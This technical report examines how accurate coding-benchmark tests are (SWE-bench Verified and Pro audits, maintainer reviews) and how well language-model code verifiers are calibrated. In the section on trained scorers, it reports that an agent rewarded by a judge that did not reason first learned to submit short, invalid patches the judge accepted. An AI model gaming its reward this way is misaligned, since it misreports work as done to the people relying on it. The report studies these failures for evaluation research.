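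These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked the 138 tasks for a strong model's repeated failures, and unfair tests are one reason for such failures. If the engineers were right, at least 82 of Verified's 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed, since the audit didn't cover the other 362. That figure is a share of tasks, not of correct patches.

An overspecified test can have a lower false rejection rate for a model that has memorized the developers' fix than for an equally skilled model that hasn't. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so a model's training data may include the fix, which lets the model supply the unstated detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needs a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. The model's written reasoning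 included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

### A successor with similar faults

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Its task descriptions also list requirements and the names that the tests rely on, which should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`. Five months later OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

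That estimate comes from two reviews of the same 286 tasks, which an automated filter had flagged based on the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts. In one review, agents built on OpenAI's Codex investigated each task several times, with access to the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Both percentages are of all 731 tasks in the benchmark, but neither review covered the 445 that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks among those would raise the figures.

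A task counts as "broken" here if its tests reject correct solutions or accept incorrect ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the Open Library project in which the description called for one space but the hidden test expected two, so a patch that followed the instructions would fail. Other tasks have tests so weak that half-finished work passes. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the totals are about 25% and 23%, so the two reviews disagreed mostly about weak tests.

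Patches can still pass the tests of a broken task. The best models had reached 80.3% on the public tasks. If 30% of those tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, either because the tests were weak or because it had guessed the hidden detail or seen the answer.

### Two model judges for 1,231 tasks

Having five or six engineers review each task is too expensive to repeat for every new benchmark. In their November study *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) tried to replace the engineers with two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They point out that it is harder to prove that a test is overspecified than that it is weak. A single wrong patch that passes shows that a test is weak, but a patch that fails may itself be wrong, so its failure doesn't prove that the test is overspecified.

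Each judge sees the task description and the tests, but not the project's code or the reference patch. It decides whether the tests would pass every correct fix that competent developers might write from the description alone. It answers on a scale from 1 to 4. A 2 means that the tests add only requirements that a careful reader would infer. A 3 means that they require one valid choice among several, such as the exact wording of an error message. A 4 means that they check how the fix was written, for example by calling a private function. A task counts as overspecified only if both judges give it a 3 or a 4.

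One task that meets this standard concerns a date field in Django that crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The only change requested in the issue is to stop the crash. The test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0". It therefore fails a patch that returns what the user typed, even though the field already treats other invalid dates that way.

Aggarwal and Hu measured the judges' own errors on tasks whose status was already known. They tuned the prompt on 138 such tasks, froze it, and scored the remaining 206 once.

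| Tasks of known status | Number | Flagged by both judges | Flagged by GPT-6.1 Sol on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench tasks left out of Verified because all three annotators thought the tests might reject valid fixes | 67 | 97% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose overly narrow tests other researchers later repaired | 45 | 78% | 89% |
| Verified tasks that annotators cleared and at least 90% of the top 30 submissions solved, with differing patches | 94 | 4% | 18% |

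Overall, the pair of judges caught 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Claude Opus 5.5 alone would have had the same rates on these tasks.

In all four tasks counted as wrongly flagged, the judges had identified a specific choice that the test expects but the description leaves open. In one, the test expects a list with its duplicates removed to be in a fixed order, the same flaw as in the first test for `distinct`. Agents pass these tasks because nearly all of them make the choice the test expects. By Aggarwal and Hu's own definition, the judges may have been right to flag these tasks, which would make the labels wrong.

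In the 89% figure, a task counts as caught whenever the judges flag it, even if they object to a harmless line and miss the real defect. Aggarwal and Hu cite a study of similar tools in which this way of counting overstated the share of caught defects by up to 54 percentage points.

The judges flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). All the judging, including the validation, cost $94. The Rogan-Gladen correction lowers the Verified figure by less than one percentage point if the judges err as often on ordinary tasks as they did in validation. They probably err more often, because the validation tasks were clear cases. Agreement between the judges, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.82 on the validation tasks to 0.61 on Verified. If the rate of wrongful flags were 10%, the top of its confidence interval, the corrected Verified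 figure would be about 17%. The rate of wrongful flags on Pro is unknown, because Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks that they could be sure were sound.

On average, the 30 best public submissions to Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Harder tasks were flagged more often, but the gap was similar among tasks that annotators expected to take under 15 minutes, at 41% and 93%.

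### Regrading 2,186 failed patches

A low success rate on flagged tasks could mean that their tests are unfair, or only that the judge flags difficult tasks. Aggarwal and Hu therefore loosened the suspect tests and reran old patches on them.

The researchers started with 2,186 patches from the top 30 submissions that had failed the tests written for the fix but no others. These patches covered 108 of the 117 flagged tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 then edited each task's tests, with instructions to relax only what the description leaves open. It saw the reference patch and the judges' objections but none of the agents' patches. The researchers accepted the edited tests only if the original buggy code still failed them and both the reference patch and the agents' previously successful patches passed them. The model produced acceptable edits for 93 tasks and declined to edit the other 15, judging that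 their tests matched the description.

Of the 2,186 failed patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests. Aggarwal and Hu resampled whole tasks and calculated a 95% interval of 52% to 69%.

In one case, a user wanted the HTML of Django's login form to include the limit on username length again. The original test checks whether an internal value is the number 255. Twenty-two of 23 regraded patches had stored 255 as text, which produces an identical page, and they passed once the test checked the HTML instead. In another case, the issue says pylint should move its data to the standard folder for program data, but the original test passes only if pylint uses the cache folder. All 30 submissions failed that test and passed a loosened version.

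The pylint case also reveals a weakness in the method. The loosened test accepts nearly any folder with pylint in its path, including a temporary one that the issue gives no reason to use. The researchers' checks ensure that an edited test is no stricter than the original and still fails the buggy code, but they don't otherwise limit how lenient it can be.

Loosening any test will let more patches through, even if the original test was fair. To measure this effect, the researchers used the 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged and that had suitable failed patches. They told the model that the tests were fine but that it had to relax one requirement anyway. Of 417 failed patches, 120 (29%) then passed. Five tasks accounted for 96 of the 120, and on the other 74 tasks only 8% of the patches passed. The researchers inspected a few patches from each of the five tasks. In four of them, the inspected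 patches fixed the case in the bug report but missed a related case that the deleted requirement had covered, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

In a second control, the model got the same prompt for both groups of tasks. The prompt left out the judges' objections and allowed the model to decline. The model left all 79 unflagged tasks alone and loosened 82 of the 108 flagged ones, after which 49% of the failed patches passed. The model doing the editing was also one of the two judges, so it may just have repeated its own opinion, which weakens this evidence.

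### From flagged tasks to a false rejection rate

The forced control allows a rough estimate of how many of the 2,186 failed patches were correct. Suppose that a share *x* of them were, and that the loosened tests pass all of these along with 29% of the wrong ones. Then

*x* + 0.29(1 − *x*) = 0.61

and *x* is about 45%, or roughly 990 patches. The control has a wide interval of its own, 13% to 45%, which would put *x* anywhere between 55% and 29%.

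According to the leaderboard, the 30 submissions produced 11,162 passing patches, 1,076 of them on flagged tasks. If all the passing patches are correct, the low count of 990 wrongful rejections and the high count of 1,331 mean that the original tests rejected 48% to 55% of correct patches on flagged tasks, and 8% to 11% over the whole benchmark. If a fifth of the passing patches are wrong, as Yu and colleagues found with their strengthened tests, the benchmark-wide rate rises to between 10% and 13%. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because the estimate leaves out correct patches rejected on the other 383 tasks.

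A filter built from these tests would thus discard about one in ten correct patches overall. It would discard about half the correct patches on a quarter of the tasks and few on the rest.

Unfair tests also affect how agents rank. If every patch that passed the loosened tests counted as a success, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank, some by up to ten places. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper limits. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, including any hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

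### What Datacurve's two percentages divide by

Datacurve, a startup, audited SWE-Bench Pro by drawing 30 tasks at random, having ten model configurations attempt each one three times, and asking a language model whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that the benchmark's tests "rejected correct implementations 24% of the time" and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. It also reported that 32% of the tests' verdicts were incorrect.

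Those statements are consistent only if 24% and 8.5% are both shares of all attempts, so that they add up to an overall error rate of about 32%. If 24% were the share of correct patches rejected and 8.5% the share of wrong patches accepted, the overall error rate would be a weighted average of the two and could not exceed 24%.

On that reading, both numbers are shares of all attempts, and the error rates as this report defines them are higher. If half of the roughly 900 attempts passed, 8.5% of all attempts were accepted in error and 41.5% were correct and accepted. Another 24% were correct but rejected, so 65.5% were correct and 34.5% were incorrect. The false rejection rate is then 24 out of 65.5, or 37%, and the false acceptance rate is 8.5 out of 34.5, or 25%. If 40% of attempts passed, the rates would be 43% and 19%, and if 60% passed, they would be 32% and 35%.

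These would be very poor tests, but the 24% figure is uncertain because all 900 attempts involve the same 30 tasks. One unfair test can account for 30 wrongful rejections, so eight such tests would be enough to produce that figure. If errors mostly affect whole tasks, the margin of error is about ±15 percentage points.

Datacurve also has a stake in the result. It builds training data for coding models and made DeepSWE, a rival benchmark. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's hand-written tests as checking what a program does and leaving the implementation open. The same model judge disagreed with these tests far less often, in 1.1% of cases for rejections and 0.3% for acceptances. This supports the judge's reliability, because a judge that erred at random would have disagreed with both benchmarks. But Datacurve checks its own tests with model judges before release, so a model judge can be expected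 to agree with them. Kim also found four DeepSWE tasks whose reference solutions fail.

In the talk *DeepSWE*, Datacurve engineer Shi (2026) says that the team's review included human experts. According to the written summary of the talk, the company's later technical report describes the measured quantity as disagreement between the tests and the judge, which is more accurate than calling it an error rate. Nobody has published the judge's error rates on patches of known correctness, so the measured disagreement cannot be corrected for the judge's mistakes.

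### Maintainers who reject their own project's patches

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, used a more demanding reference check. It hired four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. They reviewed the patches as they would in their normal work, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one.

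In its main analysis, METR found that maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, even after it adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions. On average, the share of attempts that maintainers would merge was 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests.

The adjustment is needed because maintainers are inconsistent too. METR mixed in 47 original human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, though they rated 85%, including most of those they rejected, as at least four fifths of the way to being mergeable. The reviewers also lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on, and a project's standards can change. Even so, maintainers' decisions can't serve as ground truth without some correction if they reject a third of the patches that were accepted before.

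METR corrects the maintainers' acceptance rate by dividing it by 0.68, so a model whose patches they would merge 34% of the time scores 50%. The correction shrinks the gap between the test pass rate and the acceptance rate from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2. These two gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, which the correction raises to 33%.

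Dividing by 0.68 applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to the maintainers' decisions, assuming that they reject 32% of good patches and accept no bad ones. If they also accepted 5% of bad patches, the corrected figure would be 28% instead of 33%, and the gap would grow to about 29 points. The formula also assumes that maintainers reject good patches from models and from people at the same rate, which may not hold if models write in an unfamiliar style.

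The baseline is uncertain because it comes from 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between 16 and 29 points. The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could reflect worse patches or a stricter reviewer.

The gap also isn't the tests' false acceptance rate. Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: they didn't solve the problem, they broke other code, or their quality was too low, for instance because they ignored the project's style. Tests can't detect bad style and aren't meant to, so only the first two reasons should count when measuring the tests' accuracy. Someone using tests to filter patches for a real project would care about all three.

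### How 1 in 27 and 59.4% can both be right

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The maintainers would merge a rejected patch for only one issue (3.7%). This rate is much lower than the 59.4% of audited tasks that OpenAI found to be flawed, but the two audits measured different things.

| Audit | Reference check | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
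| OpenAI, Verified | At least six engineers per task | Flawed tasks, among 138 that o3 often failed |
| OpenAI, Pro | Agents with a researcher, and five engineers per task | Broken tasks, among all 731 |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Two model judges | Overspecified tasks, among 500 and 731 |
| Datacurve | One model judge | Wrong verdicts, among about 900 attempts at 30 tasks |
| METR, failed patches | Maintainers | Issues with a mergeable patch, among 27 |

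Each of METR's issues corresponds to one benchmark task, but an issue counts only if at least one of the failed patches reviewed was good enough to merge. OpenAI counted a task if its tests would reject a correct solution, whether or not anyone had submitted one. A task with an unfair test is therefore in OpenAI's count but not in METR's if all the failed patches reviewed were wrong.

The samples differ as well. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, and such tasks are much more likely to be flawed. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions solved. METR didn't select its 31 patches at random, but took them from a pilot and a later check. Its result of 1 in 27 issues is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

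The maintainers also applied a stricter standard, since they would not merge a patch that works but is badly written. METR's figures imply that they would merge about 39% of the patches that pass the tests, before any correction for noise. They would presumably also reject many correct patches that fail the tests, for the same reasons.

A rough calculation shows that these differences are large enough to make METR's count, though low, consistent with the other audits. The top 30 submissions failed 3,838 times in total, and by the estimates above, 990 to 1,331 of those patches (26% to 35%) were correct. If METR's maintainers would merge 39% of the correct ones, they would merge 10% to 14% of all failed patches, or about three or four of 27. The chance of finding one or none would then be between 10% and 23%.

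METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, partly because human experts had already screened Verified for unfair tests. OpenAI's audit has since weakened that reason. If maintainers would merge 10% to 14% of the failed patches, METR's 24-point gap would shrink to between 16 and 18 points. METR did correct for false rejections, but the correction relied on the single case in 27 and left its results nearly unchanged.

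## Error rates and calibration of model-based verifiers

Several of these audits used language models to read code and judge whether it was correct. Developers also use such models as filters because they need neither tests nor a working copy of the project. Their error rates depend on the prompt, the code's author and the labels used to measure those rates.

### How a model judges code without running it

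A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that answers a question about the code. A trained scorer is a model that someone has trained further on attempts labelled correct or wrong. It usually answers with a single word, YES or NO, and the score comes from the probabilities it gives to the two words:

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

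Other judges produce an intermediate result before the final score or verdict. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, have an agent explore the project and write a checklist for the task, with each item weighted from 1 to 3. A second model marks which items a patch meets, and the score is the weighted share of items met. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, train a model to predict the report that the project's tests would produce and then give a pass or a fail.

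Researchers measure a judge's errors by running the real tests on the same candidates and comparing the verdicts. Sun and colleagues did this for attempts at SWE-bench Verified. Their accuracy, precision and recall imply the following rates, with about 55% of the attempts passing the tests.

| Judge | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1, prompted | 11% | 44% |
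| GLM-4.7, prompted | 16% | 31% |
| SWR-32B, trained | 23% | 27% |
| SWR-72B, trained | 19% | 27% |

The trained models are stricter and raise the ratio of correct to wrong patches about threefold, compared with twofold for MiniMax. All of these rates are poor, considering that SWE-World gives the judge the reference patch and the text of the tests. Someone filtering patches for a new issue would have neither.

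### Correct programs that judges reject

The best-known complaint about model judges on short programs is that they are too strict. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models the reference solutions to HumanEval, the Mostly Basic Programming Problems and QuixBugs, a small set of algorithms with known bugs. The models had to decide whether each program met its written description. One prompt asked only for a verdict, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table gives the percentage of correct programs that the models rejected.

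| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, explain | HumanEval, explain and fix | Mostly Basic, verdict only | Mostly Basic, explain | Mostly Basic, explain and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.6 | 78.0 | 89.0 | 36.3 | 61.8 | 69.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.9 | 43.3 | 47.0 | 33.5 | 35.1 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 43.1 | 33.9 | 44.7 |

The effect was very large for GPT-4o and modest for the other two models, though asking Claude for an explanation helped on one benchmark. Jin and Chen attribute the effect to a bias toward "over-correction", in which a request for a fix leads the model to assume that something needs fixing. The order of the steps fits this account, since the longer prompts asked for the verdict first and the models therefore gave it before writing any of the explanation.

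Two alternative prompts asked for analysis before the verdict. One had the model list the requirements and check the code against each. The other had it describe what the program should do and what the code does, then compare the two. The second cut GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval from 47.6% to 14.6%. But the study used only correct programs, so a prompt that made the model accept everything would have scored best. A follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), added a buggy version of every program and measured false acceptances as well as false rejections on five models.

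Farrag repeated that follow-up in November 2026 with six small current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. With the explain-and-fix prompt and the original scoring, their false rejection rate was 20.3%, compared with an average of 60.7% in the original results, so most of the false rejections had disappeared before anyone corrected a label. After an audit of the benchmarks, the false rejection rate was still 5.4 percentage points higher with the explain-and-fix prompt than when the models gave only a verdict.

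Farrag searched for inputs that broke the programs and found 79 defective ones that the audit had missed. With the labels corrected, the judges wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. The gap between the prompts shrank from 5.4 percentage points to 2.2, so much of the apparent over-correction was probably real bugs that the judges caught under the second prompt. The judges accepted about 1% of the buggy programs under either prompt.

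Even a 5.9% false-rejection rate matters when most code is correct. Of 100 submissions, 10 of them buggy, the explain-and-fix prompt would reject about 10 buggy programs and 5 correct ones, so a third of its rejections would be wrong. The prompt also gives the developer a proposed fix, and 93% of the fixes for buggy programs passed the task's tests. Jin and Chen's follow-up uses the fix to check the judge as well, running the original and fixed programs on tests to decide whether to overturn the rejection. In Farrag's replication, this check reversed 62 of 195 false rejections, but it requires tests, which the prompt alone does not.

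Farrag's low rates may not hold for other code. He cites RTLReview-Bench, a 2026 study in which twelve current models reviewed modules in Verilog, a hardware design language. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

### What a score of 0.9 should mean

A score is calibrated if, among all candidates that receive a score of 0.9, 90% are correct, and likewise for every other value. No finite sample has enough candidates at each exact score to check this, so researchers group similar scores into bins. The usual measure, expected calibration error or ECE, uses ten bins of equal width:

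ECE = Σ (share of candidates in the bin) × |share correct in the bin − average score in the bin|

Here is an invented scorer applied to 200 candidates, 90 of them correct.

| Score | Candidates | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Candidates × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
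| 0.3–0.4 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 15.0 |

The last column adds up to 27, and dividing by 200 gives an ECE of 0.135. More than half of it comes from the top bin, the one a filter would keep. Someone who trusted the scores in that bin would expect 95% of the code to be correct, but only 70% is.

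Small samples also inflate ECE. With only 10 candidates in a bin, the share correct differs from the true probability by chance, and ECE takes absolute values, so these differences don't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated scorer with the same spread of scores would still have an ECE of about 0.06 on 200 candidates.

The Brier score, which does not use bins, is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. The Brier score combines calibration and the ability to tell correct candidates from wrong ones in one number, so *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures.

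### Good ranking without good calibration

The AUC measures how well a verifier's scores separate correct candidates from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Each of the two lists below contains scores for five correct and five wrong candidates.

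| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the correct candidates | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Scores of the wrong candidates | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| ECE | 0.47 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.45 | 0.24 |

List A ranks perfectly, and picking its highest score always yields a correct program. But a user who kept everything above 0.9 would keep all ten candidates, including the incorrect ones. List B is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless for choosing. List B has the better Brier score, although List A is much easier to fix, since a user would need only a few labelled examples to place the threshold between 0.95 and 0.99. Adjusting List B's two values could not separate its correct candidates from its incorrect ones.

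Benchmarks of model judges often measure only how well the judges rank responses. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes CodeJudgeBench, which tested 26 judges on pairs containing one good and one bad response. A judge could rank every pair correctly and still have no usable threshold, as List A shows.

### Two scorers that select equally well

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports this difference in scorers for coding agents. The scorers read the whole record of an agent's attempt, including its commands and their output, and compute a score from the probabilities they assign to YES and NO. Their training labels come from running each task's tests.

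Two early versions, A and B, were nearly equal at choosing one attempt from several. Selecting the top-scoring attempt raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved by 4.7 percentage points with A and 4.5 with B. But A's AUC was 0.095 higher, and its expected calibration error was a third of B's. When the researchers used each version's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, the agent trained with A improved smoothly, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

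Choosing the best attempt at a task depends only on which attempt the scorer ranks first. AUC, computed here across all tasks at once, also depends on whether scores are comparable between tasks. A scorer can therefore do well on either measure and poorly on the other. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the older SWE-Gym scorer had almost the same AUC as the final SWE-RM, 0.776 against 0.783. Yet choosing from 32 attempts with the SWE-Gym scorer resolved 51.2% of issues, no better than the 51.6% resolved by a single attempt, while choosing with SWE-RM resolved 62.0%. Part of that gap may come from the SWE-Gym scorer's input limit, which is too short for many of the records.

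A scorer's calibration can change with hardly any effect on how well it selects correct attempts. Shum and colleagues varied the ratio of correct to wrong attempts in the training data and tested the scorers on attempts by the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.121 at a ratio of 2:1 and 0.541 at 1:8, but selecting from 32 attempts with these scorers resolved 71.0% and 70.6% of issues, respectively. Calibration also varied with the amount of training data. A scorer trained on 500 examples had an ECE of 0.481, seven times that of one trained on 100,000.

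The final SWE-RM had an ECE of about 0.05 on both Qwen models' attempts. The researchers then trained an agent with each of four rewards. The hybrid reward adds SWE-RM's score to a test-based reward, which is 1 if the agent resolves the issue, −0.5 if it never finishes and 0 otherwise. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved after training, with one attempt per task.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
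|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 54.8 | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Tests only | 51.8 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| SWE-RM only | – | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Poorly calibrated scorer | – | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the hybrid led tests alone by 15 tasks out of 500. That lead is small enough that a repeat might shrink it, but the hybrid also led on the other four benchmarks. The loss caused by the poor scorer is far larger.

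It is less clear whether poor calibration caused that damage. The poor scorer also had a lower AUC than SWE-RM, and it was trained on 5,000 attempts from a single source, while SWE-RM was trained on about 100,000 from several. Versions A and B also differed in their training data.

The training method gives another reason for doubt, because it rescales rewards within each group of attempts, as Group Relative Policy Optimization does. If the score is the only reward, rescaling turns List A's 0.99 and 0.95 into the same values as perfect verdicts of 1 and 0, so List A would train an agent perfectly despite its high ECE. Shum and colleagues argue that a calibrated score leaves the expected training update unbiased, but calibration alone can't ensure that. A scorer that gave every attempt the base rate would be perfectly calibrated, yet the agent would learn nothing from it. The harm more likely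 comes from wrong attempts outscoring correct ones at the same task. In a hybrid reward, the size of the scores also matters, because they are added to a fixed reward from the tests.

Sun and colleagues saw a similar collapse with a judge that gave only pass or fail. When they used a judge that didn't reason before its verdict to reward an agent, the agent began submitting short, invalid patches after about 20 steps, and the judge accepted them. In a small comparison, training the judge to reason in writing first raised its accuracy from 58% to 71%.

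### From a score to a filter

A filter needs a threshold. The direct way to choose one is to score a set of labelled candidates that played no part in training, then compute the precision and survival share at each possible cut. For the ten-bin scorer above:

| Keep scores above | Survival share | Precision | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 65% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 69% | 39% |
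| 0.9 | 30% | 70% | 53% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 more than doubles the share of correct code rejected and increases precision by only five percentage points. A team that needs 80% precision can't get it from this scorer at any of these thresholds. The precision of the chosen threshold should be measured on a second labelled set, because the threshold that looks best on the first set does so partly by chance.

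When a verifier's scores are calibrated, the reward for a correct program and the penalty for a wrong one determine the acceptance threshold. With the earlier values of +1 and −4, the threshold is 0.8. If these values change, the threshold can be recalculated without new labels.

Platt scaling converts raw scores into such probabilities by fitting a logistic curve to labelled examples:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* × score + *b*))

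Platt scaling converts a score *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(*ws* + *b*)). It needs little data because it fits only two numbers, *w* and *b*. For the ten-bin scorer, *w* is about 3.0 and *b* about −1.9, which turns a score of 0.95 into 0.72 and a score of 0.05 into 0.15. On the same 200 candidates, expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.135 to about 0.03. As long as *w* is positive, scaling keeps the candidates in the same order, so it can't improve the ranking. The scaled scores do show that no candidate is more than about 75% likely to be correct.

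Lin and colleagues tested Platt scaling on 14 open models that revised existing code to fix bugs, repair vulnerabilities or respond to review comments. The raw score came from the probabilities the model gave its own output as it wrote, so no separate judge was needed. Averaging these over the whole output worked badly because most of a revision copies code that is easy to predict, so one doubtful edit barely lowers the average. For five of the 14 models, scaling the average on bug fixes gave every revision nearly the same probability, which may produce a low ECE but can't help separate good revisions from bad ones. Using only the least probable token, the smallest unit of text the model writes, worked much better, with an ECE between 0.04 and 0.08 on bug fixes.

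The same method failed on review comments, where most models' ECE was above 0.14. Lin and colleagues therefore tried local Platt scaling, which groups similar tasks and outputs and fits a separate curve to each group. A candidate that belongs to no group gets the overall curve or keeps its raw score. Local scaling cut CodeLlama-70B's ECE from 0.21 to 0.10 when only an exact match with the developer's revision counted as correct. The improvement on bug fixes was marginal. The reported gains may be somewhat too large, because the researchers appear to have chosen the grouping settings by their results on the test set. They found that labelling 20% to 40% of the test examples, here 180 to 360 revisions, was enough to choose good settings.

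### Bounding the error among accepted code

A threshold that gave 90% precision on labelled code may, by chance, give lower precision on new code. Selective methods include a safety margin to allow for this. In *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025), a code generator outputs "I don't know" when its confidence is too low, and the method bounds the share of wrong programs among those it returns.

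For example, suppose a team wants 95% confidence that at most 10% of the accepted code is wrong, and a given threshold accepts 100 labelled candidates. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of finding four or fewer wrong programs would be 2.4%, and the chance of finding five or fewer would be 5.8%. The team can therefore use the threshold if it finds at most four wrong programs, but not if it finds five, even though the observed precision would then be 95%.

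Trying 20 thresholds and keeping the most lenient one that passes would invalidate the guarantee, since one may pass by luck. This can be avoided by fixing the order in advance, starting with the strictest threshold and stopping at the first failure. For a scorer like the one in the ten-bin example, even the strictest threshold might fail. The method would then accept no code, which is consistent with the guarantee because it only limits errors among accepted code.

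Conformal prediction, a related method, returns a set of answers and bounds how often the set omits the right one. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (2023) instead uses it to control errors in the labels a model assigns to unlabelled examples, so that the final guarantee accounts for them.

The guarantee for code assumes that the labelled candidates and the future ones are independent draws from the same source, so several attempts at one task count for less than the same number of attempts at separate tasks. The bound also applies only to the average error rate over all accepted code. A filter with a 10% error rate overall could be wrong about half of the database code it accepts.

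### When the generating model or the tasks change

A new generating model usually brings a new base rate, and this alone breaks calibration. If correct programs keep receiving the same range of scores, and wrong programs do too, then

new odds of being correct = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

A verifier score of 0.7 that is accurate when half the candidates are correct corresponds to odds of 7 to 3. If a weaker model gets only 20% right, the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/4, and a candidate with the same score has a 37% chance of being correct. AUC doesn't change, so a team that monitored only ranking would not detect the problem.

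The same arithmetic probably explains much of the result when Shum and colleagues trained mainly on wrong attempts. A scorer that is well calibrated when one attempt in nine is correct gives scores that are far too low when 67% are correct, as with Qwen3-Coder-Max. An attempt it scored at 0.5 would be correct about 94% of the time. SWE-Gym's scorer showed a similar pattern. Its ECE was 0.164 on attempts by OpenHands-LM-32B, the weakest of the three generating models, 0.223 on those by Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 0.283 on those by Qwen3-Coder-Max, but its AUC did not worsen in the same way.

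Knowing the new base rate is enough to correct these scores only if nothing else has changed. Stronger models also make subtler mistakes, as Iyengar's false acceptance rates suggested, and then wrong programs score higher than before. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) built separate test sets for different kinds of change. They train scorers on programs by small models, then test them on programs by larger models and on wrong programs that pass 70% to 90% of the tests. Another set contains programs edited to mislead the scorer. In each question, the scorer has to pick the one correct program among two to five, so the results measure ranking and can't be used to set a threshold. Separating the changes in the same way would suit a calibration study.

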